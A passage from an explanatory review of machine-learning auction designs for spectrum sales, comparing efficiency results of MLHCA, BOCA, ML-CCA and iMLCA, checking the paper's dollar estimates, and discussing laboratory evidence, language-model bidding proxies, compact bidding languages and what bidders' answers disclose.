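| ML-CCA | 2023 | 1.77 | 8.36 | 0.41 | 6.94 |
| BOCA | 2022 | not tested | 0.39 | 0.06 | 7.77 |
| MLCA with monotone networks | 2021 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 8.16 |
| Fourier-sparse models | 2020 | 1.77 | 1.54 | 0.72 | 10.37 |
| MLCA with plain networks | 2019 | 0.00 | 2.91 | 1.13 | 9.05 |
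| Clock auction | | 9.60 | 17.44 | 0.37 | 7.53 |
| Random questions | | 30.34 | 31.73 | 28.56 | 48.79 |

MLHCA has the lowest efficiency loss in every domain, though it ties for lowest in GSVM. The paper's headline claim that it cuts the loss by up to a factor of ten comes from LSVM, where the improvement over BOCA is a third of a percentage point. The MRVM result matters more because MLHCA's loss there is 2.1 points lower than ML-CCA's and 2.7 points lower than the clock auction's. The margin of error on MLHCA's own average in MRVM is about 0.6 points.

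The MRVM column also shows that this advantage is recent. With 100 questions, every design from 2019 to 2022 lost at least as much welfare as a clock auction that uses no learning. ML-CCA did slightly better than the clock auction in 2023, and MLHCA was the first to beat it by a wide margin.

The number of simulated auctions behind these averages is unclear, because the charts in *Prices, Bids, Values* list 50 per domain and an appendix lists 100. Large samples take a long time to run, since one MLHCA auction in MRVM took an average of seven days on one machine.

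The paper also counts how many questions MLHCA needed before its loss was significantly smaller than a rival's final loss:

| Domain | BOCA | ML-CCA | ML-CCA with raised clock bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSVM | not tested | 42 | 42 |
| LSVM | 58 | 42 | 43 |
| SRVM | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| MRVM | 54 | 74 | 79 |

The first 40 of these are demand queries, so a count of 42 means two value queries were enough. ML-CCA with raised clock bids takes up to 200 answers per bidder, but MLHCA passed its efficiency after 79.

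MLHCA needs more rounds than BOCA, even when it asks fewer questions. BOCA sends 40 questions at the start and then four at a time, so it finishes in 16 rounds. MLHCA asks one question per round, so it takes 100 rounds to finish, or 58 to overtake BOCA in LSVM. It calculates its value queries in blocks of four, so an auctioneer could send each block together and finish in 56 rounds, still more than three times as many as BOCA.

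### Why the two studies cannot be set side by side

In MRVM, MLCA had an efficiency loss of 3.6% with 500 questions, while MLHCA had a loss of 4.81% with 100. With monotone networks and 100 questions, MLCA's loss was 8.16%. Neither study ran both designs with the same number of questions, so it is unclear which would lose less with 500.

The clock auction's results look even more contradictory. In LSVM it lost 0.1% in the 2021 comparison and 17.44% in the 2025 one. Most of this difference comes from the assumed bidding, since the earlier figure includes profit-max bids and the later one includes only clock bids. An appendix to *Prices, Bids, Values* gives the losses for all three kinds of behaviour, and when they are matched the studies are much closer:

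| Clock auction's loss | Clock bids | Raised clock bids | Profit max |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSVM, 2021 | 17.6% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| LSVM, 2025 | 17.44% | 8.40% | 0.24% |
| MRVM, 2021 | 6.8% | 6.6% | 5.8% |
| MRVM, 2025 | 7.53% | 7.38% | 6.82% |

The remaining differences probably come from the budgets. The 2021 simulations had about 140 clock rounds in MRVM and 500 profit-max bids, while the 2025 simulations had 100 of each. The two studies also used different versions of the SATS software.

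In LSVM, MLHCA's lead over the clock auction is 17.4 points if bidders submit no extra bids in the supplementary round and 0.2 points if they choose those bids well. That range is far larger than the differences between most of the learned designs. In MRVM, the lead is between 2.0 and 2.7 points whichever behaviour the researchers assume. The strongest rival there is ML-CCA with profit-max bids, whose efficiency loss was 6.32% after 201 to 300 answers per bidder. *Prices, Bids, Values* argues that this number of answers is too low, because a profit-max bid requires a bidder to find a bundle and then value it.

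The clock auctions that governments use have a supplementary round, which the main table of the 2025 study leaves out. The 2021 version with 500 profit-max bids matches Canada's limit, but it assumes that operators pick the right 500.

### Settings tuned on the same simulator

Designers of learned auctions choose some settings, such as the number of layers in a network, by experimenting with the same program that generates the test auctions. Brero and colleagues tuned MLCA this way. BOCA's designers tried 500 network settings for every type of bidder in every domain and scored each on 100 simulated sales. MLHCA's designers used different random draws for tuning and testing, so no test auction influenced the settings, but all the draws came from the same formulas.

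Those settings are specific to the type of bidder. In MRVM, MLHCA gives a local bidder's network three layers of 20 neurons, a regional bidder's one layer of 30 and a national bidder's two layers of 20. A regulator knows which operators are national, but it cannot draw sample value functions for them to find the network that fits best. If the true values follow some other formula, the tuned settings may be poor. Neither the 2021 nor the 2025 study tunes a design in one domain and tests it in another, which would show how much efficiency such a mismatch loses.

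Tuning cannot explain all of MLHCA's lead, because its learned rivals were tuned too. BOCA had a larger advantage from tuning, because the 2025 comparison used its best published version, and its designers had picked that version's level of optimism on the test auctions. The clock auction has far fewer settings to tune, so comparisons with it are more likely to overstate the learned designs' lead.

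The evidence is also limited because MRVM imitates a single real sale. A lead of two or three points in MRVM is evidence about sales with ten bidders, weak competition and strong gains from national coverage. GSVM and SRVM provide little evidence about other kinds of sale, because several designs lose almost no efficiency in them.

Paul Tosta and colleagues published the newest test in October 2026. It uses a different generator and measures how often prices clear the market rather than how much welfare is lost. Their pricing network found clearing prices in 69% to 98% of sales, depending on the domain. An auction that adjusts prices in response to excess demand found them in 42% to 88%, even though the researchers chose its step size for each domain in hindsight. In the domain with the lowest rates, clearing prices existed in only about 72% of sales, so the network's 69% was close to the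 limit.

But they did not measure the welfare of sales that failed to clear. They also trained a separate network for each domain and say it is an open question whether a network trained on one domain would transfer to another.

### What a percentage point is worth

*Prices, Bids, Values* uses the revenue of the 2014 Canadian sale to conclude that two percentage points of efficiency are worth more than 100 million US dollars. The correct figure is about 95 million, because the paper gives the revenue as 5.27 billion US dollars, while the Government of Canada (2014) announced 5.27 billion Canadian dollars. That was 4.76 billion US dollars, according to the International Business Times' *Canada 700 MHz Wireless Spectrum Auction*.

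The mistake is small, and the paper rightly calls revenue a conservative stand-in for welfare, since winners normally pay less than their licences are worth to them. In the simulated MRVM sales, VCG payments with full information were 42.2% of welfare. If the same ratio had held in Canada, welfare would have been about 11 billion US dollars, and two percentage points of it would have been about 225 million.

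The paper's introduction also claims that one point of efficiency is worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which is harder to defend. For the Canadian sale, one point comes to 48 million US dollars based on revenue, or about 113 million with the simulated ratio. It reaches 200 million only if the base is the 20 billion from all the clock auctions of 2012 to 2014. Maruo and Kashima repeat the claim and add that higher efficiency could raise revenue, but in MRVM the more efficient MLHCA earned less than BOCA.

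The paper also estimates that the difference between asking demand queries first and last is worth more than 200 million US dollars. It gets this figure by applying the five-point gap from LSVM, which does not represent any particular sale, to the sums that real spectrum auctions raise.

The paper estimates that its mechanism would have gained over 50 million US dollars compared with every other mechanism in Canada's 2023 auction of the 3800 MHz band, the country's most recent sale at the time. Winning bids in that auction totaled 2.16 billion Canadian dollars, according to the Government of Canada's *Canadians to benefit from more competition, better coverage and higher-quality telecom services* (2023). A two-point gain on that total is 43 million Canadian dollars, which is less than 50 million US dollars. The gain could exceed 50 million if welfare was well above revenue, but the percentage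 comes from a simulation of a different sale, MRVM, which has ten bidders, while 22 qualified for the 2023 auction.

### No real bidders yet

All of these results come from simulated bidders who answer every question truthfully and without mistakes. Truthfulness is a strong assumption for both the clock auction and the learned ones. Strategic bidding changed which of two rules raised more revenue in the small clock auction of d'Eon and colleagues, and it could also change how auction formats rank by efficiency.

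Brero and colleagues, Maruo and Kashima, Paul Tosta and colleagues, and the papers that introduced BOCA and MLHCA report no tests with human bidders, no replays of bids from real sales, and no live auctions run by a learned model. A laboratory experiment could measure efficiency with human bidders, since the experimenter can assign each subject a value for every bundle and pay them accordingly.

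## Can bidders answer the questions?

Simulated bidders know the value of every bundle, but a mobile operator has to work each one out. *iMLCA* describes a bundle of licences as an input to a business plan, such as a national phone service, and its value as the profit from carrying out that plan in the best way over many years. Finding the best way is itself an NP-hard problem. A bid close to the full value may also need the approval of the company's board, and in some sales, such as those of oil drilling rights, nobody can know the exact value beforehand.

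Questions about random bundles are the hardest to answer. In a sale like Canada's, with seven blocks in each of 14 areas, a random bundle contains about 49 licences. An operator interested in only three areas would have no use for 38 or 39 of them on average, and might get five blocks in one of its areas and one in the next. Unlike a demand query, each such question would require the operator to make a new business plan, because it has none for such a network.

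### What people do in the laboratory

Scheffel, Ziegler and Bichler (2012), in *On the impact of package selection in combinatorial auctions*, tested three formats with human bidders: a clock auction, an auction that calculated approximate item prices from the bids, and hierarchical package bidding, in which the auctioneer decides in advance which packages bidders can bid on. The value models had either global or local synergies between licences, and SATS later adopted these models as GSVM and LSVM.

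In all three formats, the main source of inefficiency was the bidders' choice of packages, rather than their strategies or the auction rules. Most bidders picked a few packages early and stayed with them. In *Hierarchical Package Bidding*, Jacob, Scheffel and colleagues recorded which packages bidders evaluated and when. Most did not evaluate new packages during the auction, although they had enough time and could have earned more by doing so.

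How much this habit reduces efficiency seems to depend on the auction. In the experiments of Scheffel and colleagues, the clock auction was highly efficient throughout. *Do core-selecting Combinatorial Clock Auctions always lead to high efficiency?* (Bichler, Shabalin and Wolf, 2013) compared the newer two-phase clock auction with the simultaneous multi-round auction, long the main design for spectrum sales. *iMLCA* cites both studies as evidence that bidders focus on too few bundles too early, and that this can lead to large efficiency losses.

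These findings make the most favourable simulations of the clock auction less believable, because those simulations assume that bidders find their 100 or 500 most profitable bundles. A learned auction chooses the bundles itself, but it still needs bidders to evaluate 100 to 500 of them carefully. Real operators may be more diligent than laboratory subjects, since several bidders in Canada's 2014 sale submitted the maximum of 500 packages.

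### Ranges instead of exact values

An operator that cannot calculate a bundle's exact value can often find limits for it. When a solver stops early on a planning problem, the best plan found so far gives a lower bound on the value, and the solver's limit on how good any plan could be gives an upper bound. *iMLCA* lets bidders report these two numbers. Like MLCA, it starts with questions about random bundles, but bidders can answer with ranges as wide as they like.

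The surrogate is a support vector regression, with the bidder's own range in place of the fixed threshold below which it normally ignores errors. If the bidder reported a lower bound $\underline v$ and an upper bound $\overline v$ for a bundle, the penalty for a prediction $\tilde v$ is

$$\max\big(0,\ \underline v-\tilde v,\ \tilde v-\overline v\big),$$

so any prediction inside the range costs nothing. The auctioneer then chooses new questions in the same way as MLCA.

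Wide ranges overlap, so the auctioneer often cannot tell which allocation is best. In each round it therefore shows every bidder a provisional bundle and a price $\pi_j$ for each item. Write $\pi(x)$ for the total price of bundle $x$. The bidder must tighten its ranges until one reported bundle $x^*$ is certain to be its favourite among those it has reported:

$$\underline v(x^*)-\pi(x^*)\ \ge\ \overline v(x)-\pi(x)\quad\text{for every other reported bundle } x.$$

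Suppose the operator that values British Columbia at 80 million, Alberta at 60 and the pair at 200 has reported ranges of 60–110, 40–80 and 150–230, respectively. Its provisional bundle is the pair, and each province costs 70. Its profit would be between 10 and 90 for the pair, between −10 and 40 for British Columbia, and between −30 and 10 for Alberta. Alberta cannot beat the pair, so its range can stay as it is. British Columbia still could, so the operator must raise the lower bound for the pair to 180, lower the upper bound for British Columbia to 80, or do some of each, but it does not have to state its exact value for the pair.

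The prices come as close as possible to clearing the market for the reported bundles. Many price lists may do this equally well, so the auctioneer picks one that leaves bidders with few ranges to compare. The auctioneer bases the provisional allocation on values between the bounds, which start at the midpoint and move towards the lower bounds as the auction goes on.

Item prices may never settle every comparison, so the auction ends with a convergence phase. The auctioneer finds the allocation with the highest total of lower bounds, then checks whether it would still win if every other reported bundle were worth its upper bound. Suppose the operator has reported 70–90 for British Columbia and 150–210 for the pair, and its rival has reported 120–140 for Alberta. Splitting the provinces is worth at least 190, but giving both to the operator could be worth 210. If the operator narrows its ranges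 to 78–90 and 150–200 and the rival raises its lower bound to 125, the split is worth at least 203, which is more than the pair could be worth to the operator. In each round of this phase, bidders narrow their ranges for up to four bundles, and the permitted width halves each time. The phase ends when the check succeeds and the range for the total value of the winning allocation is no wider than 0.5%.

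The auctioneer uses the lower bounds to allocate the items and compute VCG payments, which protects truthful winners but reduces revenue. If the rival values the two provinces together at 150 but has reported a range of 100–180, it may never have to narrow that range, because even 180 is below the value of the split. Bidder 1 then pays nothing for British Columbia, but would pay 20 with exact values.

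*iMLCA* compares the two designs on the same simulated sales, with the question caps from MLCA's own tests. Revenue is again a share of welfare, here under core-selecting payments. The width of a range is the difference between its bounds divided by the upper bound, averaged over all the bundles that a bidder might want:

| Domain | Efficiency, *iMLCA* | Efficiency, MLCA | Revenue, *iMLCA* | Revenue, MLCA | Final width of ranges |
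|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSVM | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.1% | 72.4% | 46% |
| LSVM | 99.6% | 99.6% | 78.7% | 84.5% | 48% |
| MRVM | 96.2% | 96.4% | 25.1% | 40.7% | 41% |

The difference in efficiency between the two designs in MRVM is not statistically significant, and both beat the clock auction's 94.2%. The ranges started at an average width of 55%, so most hardly narrowed. A typical final range is 41% wide, running from 59 to 100.

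These results show that the auctioneer does not need exact values for most bundles. How much work this saves bidders is unclear, because the simulated bidders knew their exact values and added random errors to produce the ranges. Bidders still answer up to 500 questions, return to earlier answers and give almost exact values for the bundles they win. *iMLCA* notes that narrowing a tight range may be harder than narrowing a loose one, and suggests laboratory experiments.

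Ranges also give bidders a new way to manipulate the auction, since a bidder's payment depends on how tightly its rivals have bounded their values. In the simulations, one bidder at a time reported exact values, ranges with twice the usual random error, or the widest possible ranges. None of these strategies changed the bidder's utility significantly. The simulations did not include bidders who combined these strategies with false values.

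### Language models that answer for the bidder

A language model could reduce the number of questions by drawing conclusions from what a bidder writes in plain language. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) gives each bidder a software agent, or proxy, that talks to the bidder and bids on its behalf. The auction uses Lahaie and Parkes's procedure, which revises an allocation and bundle prices until every bidder is satisfied. Each proxy keeps a list of bundles with their values, and gives any other bundle the value of the most valuable listed bundle it contains.

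The classical proxy in this procedure uses no language model. When its bidder prefers another bundle, the proxy asks for that bundle's value, then asks again with one item removed at a time to learn which items matter. Huang and colleagues replaced it with proxies that prompt a language model with a description of the sale and the conversation so far. The model decides whether to ask for a value, ask about a choice at given prices, or declare the bidder satisfied. In a stronger version, it also estimates a value for every bundle the bidder has not discussed, and the proxy multiplies each estimate by 0.75 to avoid overbidding. In the best version, the model first asks one open question of its choice about what the bidder wants.

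The tests used three small sales, one of electronics, one of jams, and one of scooters and bicycles, each with six items and three bidders at a time. The 27 bidders were simulated too. A language model described each bidder's tastes and reasons for buying, attached dollar values to some bundles, and then derived values for all 64.

| Proxy | Exchanges with the bidder to reach 75% efficiency |
|---|---|
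| Classical | 10 |
| Language model, same kinds of question | about 10 |
| With estimated values | 4 |
| With estimated values and an open question | 2 |

Huang and colleagues report a fivefold reduction in the exchanges needed to reach 75% efficiency, from ten to two, but 75% is a low target. To go further, they built a hybrid that switches to the classical method after ten rounds and gradually phases out the estimates. The hybrid also eventually reached full efficiency, but it needed about ten more exchanges than the classical proxy to learn a bidder's values exactly.

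GPT-4o-mini, a small model, played both the proxies and the bidders, and it may understand descriptions in its own style better than descriptions written by people. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave similar values when it read the same descriptions, which shows that they are clear to language models but not that they resemble what people would write. Estimating a value for every bundle is also impossible with 98 licences.

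*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) avoids that problem by putting a surrogate between the proxy and the allocation. Its setting is course allocation, where students want sets of courses and pay no money. Each student first rates courses in the usual form and then writes one free-text description. A language model uses the description to answer about 300 questions about which of two schedules is better, and the answers train a monotone network. In simulations with unlimited places, where students did not compete, they received schedules worth 19.3% more to them than schedules based on the form alone. An earlier design in which students answered 20 such questions themselves gained 14.2%.

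The proxy answered only about 72% of the questions correctly, and 26% of students ended up with a worse schedule. To see how accuracy matters, the researchers replaced the language model with a program that made random mistakes at a set rate:

| Correct answers | Average change in schedule value | Students better off |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | +26.5% | 84.5% |
| 65% | +18.0% | 71.9% |
| 60% | +4.3% | 52.9% |
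| 55% | −14.2% | 26.1% |

Soumalias and colleagues prove that the student's true values minimise the training loss as long as the proxy is right more than half the time. But at 55% accuracy the proxy did harm, so the proof is a poor guide to training on 300 answers. Using the real language model also helped less than using the program with 70% accuracy. The gap could be partly chance, but a model that misreads a description will probably repeat the mistake, which does more damage than scattered errors.

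Both studies mostly used small models from 2024, and today's models would probably make fewer mistakes. Soumalias and colleagues piloted the more capable GPT-o1, which answered over 80% of the questions correctly, but they stopped the test because of its cost.

### When the proxy's mistake becomes a bid

In MLCA, a surrogate only chooses questions, whereas a proxy's estimates are themselves reports, so its errors can affect who wins and how much they pay. If a proxy estimates that a bundle worth 80 to its bidder is worth 120, it bids 90 after the 25% discount, and the bidder could win and pay up to 10 more than the bundle is worth. The discount can also make a bidder lose. If the proxy correctly estimates a bundle's value at 100, it bids 75 and loses to a rival's bid of 80.

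The bidder may not notice either mistake. In the design of Huang and colleagues, the language model can declare its bidder satisfied without asking, and it estimates values for bundles that the bidder has never discussed. In the course design, a student sees neither the 300 answers nor the network that represents their preferences. An auctioneer could limit the damage by using proxies only to choose questions and asking bidders to confirm their values for any bundles they might win. Neither design does this, and it would require bidders to do some of the work that the proxies save them.

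Huang and colleagues also assume that bidders tell their proxies the truth. They point out that a profitable lie is hard even to define in free-form language, which might discourage manipulation but also makes the incentives harder to analyse.

### A bidding language made for one market

Another way to reduce the number of answers is to give bidders a compact language, which describes many bundles with a few numbers. This is especially useful when bidders want many units of each item. Schneider (2011), in *Compact Bidding Languages and Supplier Selection for Markets with Economies of Scale*, notes that even small sales of this kind are too complicated for full reports. Five items with 100 units each allow more than ten billion bundles, but a supplier might describe its costs with only a few prices and volume discounts.

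On the form used for course allocation at business schools such as Wharton, students enter one number per course and adjustments for pairs of courses, which is the structure of a quadratic surrogate. Students enter these numbers themselves and can check them, unlike the surrogate's weights. But Soumalias and colleagues cite laboratory evidence that students make little use of the adjustments and sometimes enter values that contradict their own preferences. The language model helped because it corrected for such errors. When the simulated students made about half as many mistakes, it improved their schedules by only 3.9%, which was not statistically significant.

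Hierarchical package bidding is a compact format for spectrum auctions. According to Jacob and colleagues, it was the first combinatorial format the US Federal Communications Commission used. The auctioneer arranges the licences in a tree, for example with provinces grouped into regions and regions into the whole country. Finding the winners is quick because the auctioneer only compares the best bid on each package with the total of the best bids on its parts, working up from the bottom.

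The speed depends on treating a bidder's bids as independent. Suppose bidder 1 bids 200 for British Columbia and Alberta together, and bidder 2 bids 100 for one province and 130 for the other, which is what each is worth to it alone. Bidder 2 wins both because its bids total 230, although the pair is worth only 150 to it. A rule that each bidder can win only one package would prevent this. But Jacob and colleagues show that such side constraints, including limits on how much spectrum one operator may hold, make the problem NP-hard again.

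They also found that the format can favour a national bidder, because smaller bidders have to coordinate to beat its bid for a large package. Scheffel and colleagues found that the format performed about as well as the clock auction even where a hierarchy was difficult to design, but the clock auction had advantages where the hierarchy did not fit what bidders wanted. Any fixed formula may fit bidders' preferences badly. A learned surrogate may too, but it does not restrict what a bidder may report.

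### What the answers give away

Even a bidder who can answer easily may not want to, because each answer reveals something. Hwang (2026), in *Portfolio Preference Elicitation in Institutional Crossing Markets*, studies this problem on platforms where large investors trade shares with each other away from the public exchanges. An investor values a whole list of purchases and sales, since one trade can offset the risk of another. If $d$ lists the trades, with negative numbers for sales, its value is

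$$v(d)=\theta^{\top}d-\tfrac12\,d^{\top}Hd,$$

where $\theta$ measures how much the investor wants each trade and $H$ contains the costs of risk and illiquidity. Two sets of trades $g$ and $h$ are worth $-g^{\top}Hh$ more together than apart. For two shares with a risk cost of 1 each and a correlation of 0.8, buying one unit of both is worth 0.8 less than the sum of the separate purchases, while buying one and selling the other is worth 0.8 more.

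Hwang's platform asks questions in the same order as the hybrid auction in *Prices, Bids, Values*, including the bridge bid. In simulations based on American, Korean, Japanese and German share data, it achieved 88% of the best possible welfare with 18 questions per investor. Asking only one kind of question achieved about half.

But an answer can reveal that an investor must sell to reduce its holdings, wants to hedge a risk or expects a price to rise, and others who learn this can trade against the investor. Hwang therefore compares questions about exact shares with questions about baskets, which combine broad market exposures with an adjustment in particular shares. Questions about exact shares lead to higher welfare when disclosure costs little, and questions about baskets do better when it costs a lot. The auctioneer's choice of question then depends on both how much an answer helps the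 allocation and how much revealing it costs the bidder.

Spectrum bidders face a similar risk, since their values reflect their business plans. MLCA keeps answers secret, but its questions depend partly on rivals' answers. An operator that keeps getting questions about Alberta without British Columbia might guess that a rival wants British Columbia, although the shuffled marginal questions make this harder. *iMLCA* reveals more by design, because it shows bidders provisional bundles and prices in every round. A language-model proxy would hold a written account of the operator's plans, so a leak could expose the reasons behind the bids as well as the amounts.
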